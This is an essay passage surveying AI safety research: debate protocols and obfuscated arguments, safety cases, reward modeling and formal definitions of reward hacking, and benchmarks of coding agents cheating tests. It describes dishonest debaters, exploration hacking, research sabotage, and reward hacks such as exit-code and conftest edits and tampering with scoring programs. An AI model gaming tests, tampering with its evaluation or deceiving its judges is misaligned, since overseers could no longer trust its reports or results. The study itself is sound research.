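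Others still use the formula, but in a smaller role. In 2025 Nayebi based the score for avoiding irreversible changes, one of the five ranked scores, on an extension of AUP. The score for keeping the off switch working ranks higher, so finding a way around the penalty would not by itself give the AI a reason to disable the switch.

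## Proofs move the objections to their assumptions: AI debate

Critics of impact measures could often take a formula and calculate how an agent would get around it. Critics of AI debate could not do the same with its first theorem, because the proof takes two lines and relies on a textbook result. The important objections are to the theorem's assumptions about the debaters and the judge.

### Lying and refuting a lie

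*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a zero-sum game between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who said the most useful true things.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or hotel prices, because good debaters go straight to the deciding point. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a single move in Go can tell which of two masters is probably better by counting the score at the end of a game.

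AI debate depends on the informal claim that, in a debate, it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, AIs that learn to win debates should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They also stated the idea formally, with a computer program in place of the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. If an AI shows the program a solution, the program can check it even if it couldn't have found it, as anyone can check a completed sudoku. The program can decide still more questions if a second AI can reply and the first can respond. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can also grow polynomially and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can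 decide any question in PSPACE. This is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting up to a hundred-digit number, for instance, would take far longer than the age of the universe but needs only enough memory for a hundred digits.

One of their examples is counting primes. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 169. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are 95 below 500 and 74 above. Bob replies that the second figure is wrong, so Alice has to split that one too. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 871, which Alice needs to be prime. The judge finds that it is 13 × 67, so Bob wins. The judge only had to add some numbers and check whether one of them was prime.

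Bob won because he knew which half contained the lie. If the range went up to a hundred-digit number, no real debater could count the primes in either half. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. But that assumption also removes the question that the English version left to experiment, because a debater who can compute anything can always refute a lie.

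Irving and colleagues named this idealization in their conclusion, along with the assumption that the judge never makes mistakes, and they called the theorem an analogy. Many of the worries they listed were about human judges, who might believe whatever they want to hear or lose track of a long debate. Another worry came from the formal version. Suppose Alice claims that a simulation of a million coin flips produced only heads. Bob can make her defend any single flip, but it is plausible for one coin to land heads.

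The paper's only formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the debates. The debaters searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, so they were much closer to the perfect players the theorem assumes than anyone arguing in English could be.

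### Physics puzzles

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe tests they ran with people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle, one honest and one defending a wrong answer, argued in front of a judge who didn't understand it. In a typical puzzle, the judge had to decide whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In the early debates, even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour couldn't reliably pick the right answer.

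At first, the dishonest debaters evaded questions. When an opponent asked an awkward question about an iceberg of uneven density, one of them pretended not to understand it and asked a different question. The researchers therefore imposed a structure in which each debater made a few short claims, the other objected to some of them, and the debate continued with one of the objections. Whoever won the last, very narrow dispute won the debate.

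The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. It is hard to be precise about physics in 250 characters, so they could wait to see which part of their argument was attacked and then claim to have meant whatever suited them. In response, the researchers added cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement, and the copy wouldn't know how the debate had gone since. The judge could then see whether the copy's answers contradicted what the opponent said later. AI systems are easy to copy, but the human debaters had to use substitutes, such as a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate.

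Another trick was to approach a problem in a misleading way, so that a series of true statements pointed to the wrong answer. Objecting to any one statement was useless, so the researchers let debaters argue about whether the statements together supported the answer. They also had to change the scoring, because if something is 98% likely and a liar says 99.99%, the liar looks better 98 times out of 100. The new rule penalized the liar so heavily in the other two cases that an honest debater scored better on average.

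People found these tricks by trying to cheat. They could not have derived them from the theorem, because its debaters exchange exact statements with a judge who understands them perfectly.

### A mistake that neither debater can find

One dishonest strategy still worked under all the new rules. Suppose two debaters watched someone open a safe yesterday, so both know that some six-digit code works, but not which one. The dishonest debater claims that no code does. He splits this into two claims: that no code from 000000 to 499999 opens the safe, and that no code from 500000 to 999999 does. The honest debater knows that one of them is false, but she has to guess which. He then splits the claim she picks into two more, and they repeat this until, after 20 rounds, they reach a single code for the judge to try. It opens the safe in only about one debate in a million, so she almost always loses.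 Cross-examination doesn't help her, because he doesn't know which claim is false either.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this an obfuscated argument. Their own example was a number so large that nobody could find its factors, though a quick test proves that it has some. They thought a judge might see through that one, because everyone knows that factoring is hard. But they also gave a recipe for defending any false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

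| Claim | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | True | False |
| If A, then F | False | True |

As in formal logic, "If A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Exactly one of the two claims is false, and anyone who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which one. The debater can split each claim again with a new fifty-fifty statement, so that one claim in four is false. After ten rounds, one in 1,024 is false.

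An actual debater chooses subclaims that sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. They wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 steps when it was less than half complete. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument has a mistake somewhere but that it's impossible to say where, which is exactly what the honest debater said about the safe.

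Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had pointed out, years before the experiments, that perfect play might require more computation than any debater has. The experiments showed that people could create this problem on demand in ordinary language, so it wasn't confined to a few mathematical curiosities.

### From physics back to theorems

Barnes and Christiano then restated the problem in terms of the original theorem. With unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the class NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are too long for anyone to write out. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to questions in the much smaller class MA. Roughly, these are questions with a proof short enough to write down in full and check using some random choices. Debate had been attractive because it seemed to avoid the need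 to write out the full argument.

A reader suggested having both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, so that the honest one could quote the passage that was wrong or unsupported. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write out. Four years later, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol with the same limitation in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, provided that the debaters write out the complete argument in terms a person could judge. For example, a programmer would have to document every piece of the code in a way that already answered every plausible criticism. Someone who claimed that no combination opens a safe would have to list every combination, which is feasible with six digits but not with six hundred.

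*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) tries to keep the arguments short by changing who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In each round, the scoring compares Bob's estimates for the subclaims with his earlier estimate for the claim they came from. At the end, the human judge checks one small claim directly. Alice gains only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors.

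Suppose Alice is the one claiming that no code opens the safe. Bob says there is a 50% chance that the right code is in the first half of the codes, and that if it isn't, it is certainly in the second half. Both statements are consistent with his belief that some code works. To gain anything, Alice has to say whether 50% is too high or too low, and she doesn't know.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two main results. An honest prover with a suitable argument can earn a minimum reward against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has. For every dishonest prover, there is an estimator who can keep the prover's average reward below that minimum, using not much more computation than the prover does. The second result covers averages over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about some of them. It also establishes only that the estimator's strategy exists. The proof's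 procedure for constructing that strategy requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice.

### Which arguments are stable?

The first result requires a stable argument. Suppose Alice, who is honest, has a proof with 100 necessary steps. Bob, who is dishonest, says that her conclusion is false but that each step is 99% likely to be right. His claims are consistent if he adds that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be wrong. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on any step, so Alice gains very little by challenging him.

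An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. The current definition uses a number, ρ. If Bob's estimate for each part is off by at most some amount, his estimate for the whole can be off by at most ρ times that amount. The table applies this to a claim with five true subclaims. The last column gives ρ¹⁰, which is roughly the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal when the argument is ten levels deep, ignoring constant factors.

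| What the claim needs | Largest error if Bob is 1 point off on each subclaim | ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five subclaims | 5 points | 5 | 9.8 million |
| Any three of the five | 1.7 points | 1.7 | 165 |
| Any one of the five | 1 point | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the protocol does no better than the old kind of debate with someone choosing at random where to look.

The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the July 2026 version that three new co-authors found and fixed the error. A mistake in Harms's formula for corrigibility also went uncorrected for about a year, but Harms found it himself.

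Beth Barnes, who had led the tests with people, commented on the original definition in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer summary of the work. Barnes admired the formalization but thought the definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The new definition admits these arguments, but the protocol does little for them, as the first row of the table shows.

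Barnes also thought that the protocol didn't solve the original physics examples. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty had always been telling a good long argument from an obfuscated one. Some knowledge may also have no stable argument behind it. For example, an AI might learn to translate a language by noticing patterns in a huge amount of text, but be unable to justify a translation in steps that a person could check.

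Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to get credit for it, but a dishonest one can't expect to gain. They also proved that stable arguments exist wherever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, because most of the evidence can be right even if a few pieces are wrong. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics tests might have done better with more independent evidence.

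But this reply assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are. Five newspapers that copied the same report, for example, are not five independent pieces of evidence. If developers rely on voting to make arguments stable, then safety also depends on this assumption. Because one bad step can ruin a mathematical proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and using debate for claims that rest on evidence.

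Another commenter found an assumption missing from the summary by asking what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. If she had secretly seen the code for the safe, she could pick the half that doesn't contain it, correctly say which way Bob's 50% is wrong, and be rewarded for defending a lie. Irving answered that the two debaters are supposed to have the same abilities, and in the paper they share a set of functions, written as a script A, that both can call. He was surprised that the word "heuristic" wasn't in the final text, and thought the authors had taken the assumption for granted for so long that they forgot to state it.

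A third commenter asked about judges with a consistent bias, who might find pleasant claims more probable than unpleasant ones. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could force Bob to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He said one question is whether an exhaustive debate, which follows every argument to the end, would give good answers. Another is whether training on short debates gives the same answers. The theorems are about the second question, but a biased judge can make even an exhaustive debate give bad answers.

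### A safety case with blank boxes

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an imaginary AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in a data center with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time before the developers reset everything. The main danger is that it will sabotage the research by reporting false results.

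The argument has four parts: training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, the best play is honest in nearly all cases, continued training keeps the system honest once it is in use, and the few remaining errors can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues present this as a tree of claims, with a box under each line of argument for the evidence and for notes on what might defeat the argument.

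The first part could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying a winning strategy, so training never reinforces it. For instance, an AI might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. They call their belief that it is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch" and leave that evidence box blank.

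Buhl and colleagues also leave the box for stability blank. Even if it were filled, human judges might make systematic errors, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest problems. A dishonest debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, one of the first tricks that people tried in 2019. Cross-examination was meant to prevent this, but prover-estimator debate, which deals with obfuscated arguments, doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two.

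The last two parts depend on the setting. Continued training can correct a system that makes occasional harmless mistakes, but it comes too late if a single mistake is catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

Most of this document is in ordinary English, but a critic can object to it almost as precisely as to a theorem because, unlike the 2018 claim about lies and refutations, it lists its premises one by one. A critic who doubts that judges are reliable can go to the box for that claim and see what else in the argument depends on it.

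### Debates between language models

According to Buhl and colleagues, debate helped judges choose the right answer in most earlier experiments, and the exceptions had few rounds or debaters who knew little that the judge didn't. These results don't show whether obfuscated arguments are common. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original tests had been too weak to detect the problem.

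In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, to debate questions about long reading passages as prover and estimator. Stronger models supplied the correct answers at the end of each debate. The training failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover gained little or nothing. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time, even though it had access to the passage.

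Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and say that the failure isn't just a matter of scale. Their results don't support such a general conclusion. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, so it never learned to respond to the incentives. The models are also very weak by 2026 standards. Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation, and their debates were too shallow to produce much of it. But the experiment does illustrate the gap in the second theorem between a strategy that exists and one that a model can find.

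A different objection would stand even if training worked perfectly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can still disclose information they shouldn't. A debater can usually support an answer with many different true statements, and one with another purpose can choose those that serve it. This is a counterexample to the assumption that safety requires only a correct answer honestly defended, so no proof about which debater wins can answer it.

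### Would prose have been enough?

The 2018 theorem made it easy to overlook how hard it can be to find a mistake. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have the unlimited computing power it assumes, but they had hoped that clever shortcuts would let debaters get much of the benefit anyway. They later called this hope "overly optimistic". The plain English claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie gave less reason for that hope, since anyone who has tried to find the error in a long, confidently written and slightly wrong argument has some reason to doubt it.

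So critics would probably have reached the objection without the theorem. The physics debaters didn't need complexity theory to exploit the weakness, and the example of the safe with a six-digit code is enough to explain it. But the theorem made the weakness easier to find, because unlimited computing power was one of only two idealizations that Irving and colleagues named when they asked for better theoretical models.

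The repairs would have been much harder to judge if they had been stated only in prose. The rule "let the other side estimate probabilities" solves the problem of the safe, but it gives almost no help with a proof that needs every step. No one could have worked that out, or discovered that the first definition of stability was wrong, without a definition to examine. The mathematics was less useful for finding unstated assumptions. The assumption that Alice and Bob know the same things was in the notation all along, but it came to light only when a reader asked a one-line question.

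## General definitions turn examples into impossibility results: reward modeling

AI debate began with a plain English claim and a theorem, and people tested it on hard questions only afterwards. Reward modeling began with working software, which researchers had by 2017, along with some odd failures. A long proposal, mostly in prose, followed in 2018, and a general theorem about reward hacking in 2022.

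### Scores learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but a backflip has no score, so somebody has to supply one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes two ways of doing this for a simulated robot. In the first, the researchers spent two hours writing a formula based on things like the robot's rotation and height, and a robot trained on it learned to flip. In the second, a person spent less than an hour comparing about 900 pairs of short video clips, and the robot trained on those comparisons did more elegant backflips.

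Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain how the comparisons become a reward. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, gives each clip a score and uses the scores to predict the person's choice:

chance of preferring clip A = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Here A and B are the two clips' scores. If clip A scores 3 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance is 88%. Training adjusts the network to fit the person's answers, so the scores barely change if the person picks clip A and change a lot if the person picks clip B. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 88% to 84%. Meanwhile, the agent trains to get higher scores from the reward model, and the next comparisons use clips of its latest attempts.

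A trained reward model is a formula in the sense that it gives every clip a number, but nobody wrote the formula or can read it. So critics can't find an exploit with a few lines of algebra, as they did with the shutdown button. To find one, someone has to train an agent on the model's scores and watch what it does.

OpenAI reported one such exploit in 2017. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

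The learning algorithm worked as intended here. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that if two situations look the same on the screen, a reward model can't learn from people's ratings which one is good. The hand is a counterexample to the assumption that the evaluator can see what matters. Casper and colleagues consider that problem tractable, but they are less hopeful about tasks that are hard to judge even with full information. They cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

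The other early exploit appeared when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training rather than throughout it. Agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they kept up the same rally forever. The reward model had learned only part of what wins a game, and it received no new comparisons that could have corrected it.

### A proposal that lists its own problems

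*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed reward modeling as a general way to build AI that acts on its user's intentions. The paper is mostly prose, but it explicitly assumes that a model can learn those intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy" and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

For tasks that people can't easily judge, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which the user first trains AI assistants to help evaluate the results. A user who wants an AI to write a fantasy novel can't read every draft, but other AIs could summarize the plot and check the spelling. The user can train those assistants by reward modeling too, because their tasks are simpler. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the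 AIs trained with their help.

Leike and colleagues aimed to solve every problem of badly specified goals at once, including side effects and resistance to shutdown. They supported this with a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. The function rewards the agent only when its history is one of the possible histories in which it behaves well, so an agent that gets the highest possible reward will behave well. The proof is valid, but it assumes that someone has already sorted good histories from bad ones, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that a real model might be unable to learn such a function from a reasonable amount of data.

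They then discussed five difficulties. People might be unable to provide enough feedback. The reward model might give poor scores in unfamiliar situations. The agent might hack the reward, or do something unacceptable before anyone could object. It might also fail to learn the right behavior from a correct reward.

Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into gaming, in which the agent exploits errors in the reward function, and tampering, in which it interferes with whatever computes the reward. Their example of gaming came from an earlier Atari experiment, in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. They called gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling" and warned readers not to treat their proposal as a plan that would work if carried out.

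The proposal left little for a critic to expose, and the discussion under Vika's forum post *New safety research agenda* (2018) produced no specific exploit. The researcher Wei Dai asked whether the proposal was new, since Christiano had already suggested something similar. Dai also asked why it assumed the human user was safe, when a very capable AI might change the user's surroundings so much that the user's judgments stopped making sense. Leike agreed this was important but said it was outside the scope of the paper, which was about aligning one agent with one user.

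Dai didn't think anyone could separate the two problems. In one example, the user is itself an AI, whose preferences are sensible in familiar situations and random elsewhere. A definition of alignment that ignores the user's own flaws implies that a helper serves this user even when it acts on the random preferences, which Dai thought many people would find unacceptable. The example is close to a counterexample to reward modeling, because a more accurate reward model would only copy the random preferences more faithfully.

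The most technical question was about one of the few formal passages. Leike and colleagues had compared recursive reward modeling to logical statements of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …". A commenter couldn't see how splitting a sum like 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into smaller sums fitted this pattern. Leike replied that the agents don't split up the task. One agent proposes a plan x, another looks for its worst weakness y, and the plan passes if no weakness the second agent could raise rules it out. The commenter was satisfied, and nobody asked what level of accuracy counted as "sufficiently high accuracy".

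### When a proxy is hackable

The theorem of 2022 suggests one answer. A reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, meaning what people really want. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward:

proxy(new) > proxy(old) and true(new) < true(old)

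The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 and considers two simpler reward functions for the robot.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy for attic and bedroom | Proxy for attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable. A robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. The two-room proxy ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward.

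Ignoring finer details can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the true values. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy assigns 1 to each. The proxy correctly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, since they are worth 2.5 in total. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the proxy still gives the same ranking, which is now wrong.

So far the robot has had only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If it can also clean a room on some days and skip it on others, the safe proxy stops being safe. Here is one change of policy, with rewards averaged per day.

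| | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy for attic and bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 50% of days | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| New policy | 60% | 50% | 30% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Skalse and colleagues proved that with nearly every proxy, an agent can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing in each situation. If we treat these frequencies as the coordinates of a point, each reward has an arrow pointing in the direction in which it rises fastest. When the two arrows point in even slightly different directions, some small step raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The agent can take that step if its set of policies has some room in every direction. In that case, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones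 that give every policy the same value.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, which good training should find, because that set includes policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving it. It also applies to policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic.

With a finite list of policies, like the original eight, useful unhackable proxies can exist, but not if the list has exactly two policies. A proxy can then rank the two as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent, rank them the other way round, which makes it hackable, or rate them equally, which makes it trivial. Skalse and colleagues overlooked this case when they stated that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected theorem that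 excludes it.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that when an agent has a broad set of policies, no narrower reward, even one that leaves out only minor details, is safe however hard the agent pursues it. Before 2022, a reader could treat each reward hacking story as a mistake in one reward function and suppose that such a reward might be safe. If "sufficiently high accuracy" means that raising the learned reward can never lower the true one, only a perfect ranking is accurate enough.

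The theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful change, or that the change does much harm. A robot trained as far as possible on the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom will clean both every day. Even if it never enters the kitchen, its true reward is at least 2, compared with 1.5 under the old policy, so training on this proxy leaves the owner better off even though the proxy is hackable.

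Skalse and colleagues recognized this gap, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also called their definition arguably too strict, because it treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward the same as the reverse. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, though no dishwashing robot would come across that policy in training. But they also wrote that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which is stronger than what they had proved. The theorem shows that the proxy alone can't guarantee safety, so any guarantee has to come from limits on the policies or the training. They recommended such limits, along with checking a trained policy before using it.

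The criticism of this theorem differed in kind from the criticism of the equations for corrigibility and impact. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) did not dispute the proof but objected that a definition under which almost every proxy fails is "clearly too restrictive", since it can't separate the proxies that cause trouble from the ones that don't.

### Staying close to known behavior

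Their own definition starts from a base policy, such as the way people normally drive. They require a proxy to be correlated with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. They call such a proxy hackable if an agent that pursues it perfectly can get a lower true reward than the base policy.

The cleaning robot example shows the difference. If the base policy cleans each room on a random half of days, its average true reward is 1.5. The attic-and-bedroom proxy has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward and the attic-only proxy 0.58, so both are reasonable proxies. Training on the attic-and-bedroom proxy gives a true reward of at least 2, so it is not hackable in the new sense, but the attic-only proxy is still hackable because training on it can give a true reward of 1.

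In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. Self-driving cars trained on speed alone block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

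Human drivers hardly ever do that, which suggests a remedy: let the agent pursue the proxy, but penalize it for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved the following bound:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Both gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations. The correlation is r, and D measures how differently the agent and the base policy spend their time. Suppose r is 0.8 and human drivers are stopped on a ramp 1% of the time. If an agent is stopped there 10% of the time and otherwise drives as they do, D is about 0.8, and the formula guarantees a real improvement only if the proxy rises by at least 0.54 standard deviations. If the agent is stopped there half the time, D is about 24 and the proxy has to rise by almost 3 standard deviations.

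They tested the remedy in simulations where they could calculate the true reward. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in four cases, using the penalty strength that worked best.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
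| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 |
| Insulin doses | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 |

Training on the proxy alone made every result worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty made every result better. The theory also explains a choice of penalty that is otherwise easy to get wrong. An agent that pays for insulin may give slightly less at each dose, so every dose is close to normal but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalizing only unusual doses therefore left patients slightly worse off than the base policy, while penalizing unusual blood sugar as well helped them.

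For language models, the new theory changed less. Developers already penalized a model for straying from its earlier responses, though they measured the distance differently, and that penalty scored 16.8 in the same test. Laidlaw and colleagues also couldn't train the language model directly on its "true" reward, because with enough training the model hacked that reward too.

The guarantee has a limitation that matters for the 2018 proposal. Leike and colleagues wanted agents that could surprise people, as the program AlphaGo did in a famous game of Go when its 37th move was one no human would have recommended. D is infinite for an agent that does something the base policy never does, so the bound guarantees nothing. The penalty applies equally to a brilliant new move and a new way of cheating. A developer also needs some idea of r, which is hard to estimate without knowing the true reward.

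Later papers have used both definitions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy yields one that is no longer hackable under a version of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the strict definition to agents that plan with a learned model of the world, which Leike and colleagues had suggested as a way to foresee unacceptable outcomes. It proves a similar impossibility result that, unlike the earlier one, also holds for finite lists of policies.

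### Cheating on software tests

Much of the reward hacking researchers measured in 2026 involved language models writing code, where the proxy is usually a set of automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small tool for reading data files to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

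Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking, which makes it a third definition. An agent that passes 100% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 points. But if an earlier version of its program passed 50% and 45%, the agent has raised both the proxy and the true reward, which isn't hacking by either of the formal definitions. The gap also doesn't show whether a program games the tests or its parts just don't work well together. Since combining features is harder than building them one at a time, smaller models might have larger gaps simply because they are worse programmers.

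Other researchers have tried to detect the cheating itself. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in text-based games, so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent used one. This method can't count loopholes that nobody planted. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) covers 38 tasks in which an agent can read the program that scores its work and, in some settings, edit it. A separate evaluator in an isolated container recalculates the result using data the agent never sees, so the design can detect tampering as well as gaming.

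*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies two ways a program can exploit the testing process. An exit-code hack ends the test run early with the code that signals success, and a conftest hack alters a settings file that the testing software loads first. The researchers read 200 submissions of each kind that their automatic check had labeled as hacks and found that all 400 labels were correct, so false alarms are rare, probably under 1%. This doesn't show how many hacks the check missed, or how often models cheat in ordinary use.

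### Predictions and hindsight

These cases support the 2018 prose, except on whether tampering would be a problem in practice. Leike and colleagues had separated tampering from gaming, but they called the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and weren't sure it would matter outside them. Altering the test software is tampering, and by 2026 researchers could collect hundreds of examples. The strict definition also covers tampering, since it is another policy with a high proxy reward, but nobody could have learned from the theorem that coding agents would target the settings file.

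The prose did well partly because experiments had come first. The Pong players and the robot hand date from 2017, and the result with the frozen Atari reward model had already been published when Leike and colleagues warned about it. The formal work also came after the examples. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that other researchers had already used to demonstrate reward hacking, so its success there is more a fit to known cases than a prediction. Still, the definition suggests looking for trouble in behavior that the base policy rarely produces, and it gives developers a penalty they can test. The strict theorem is less useful for predicting particular failures, but it shows that patching the proxy will never make it completely safe, which no number of experiments could have shown.

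Predictions made in prose were also harder to disprove. Leike and colleagues wrote that more capable agents might misbehave in more surprising ways, or might behave better because they are more competent. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in larger models, which fits the second possibility, but larger gaps would have fit the first.

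## Searching written rules for contradictions: behavior specifications

A reward model learns what people want from their choices. Developers also write down much of what people want in behavior specifications, and researchers have begun to search these documents for flaws.

### Ranked rules and explained reasons

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the levels from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule. If a developer sets up a model as a library assistant that prints any book in full, the model should still refuse when printing a book would violate its author's rights. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

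Much of the rest consists of defaults. Changing a user-level default takes an explicit instruction, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, a model playing a realistic pirate may swear. The document also includes short examples of good and bad answers. In one, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without asking the user to justify the request.

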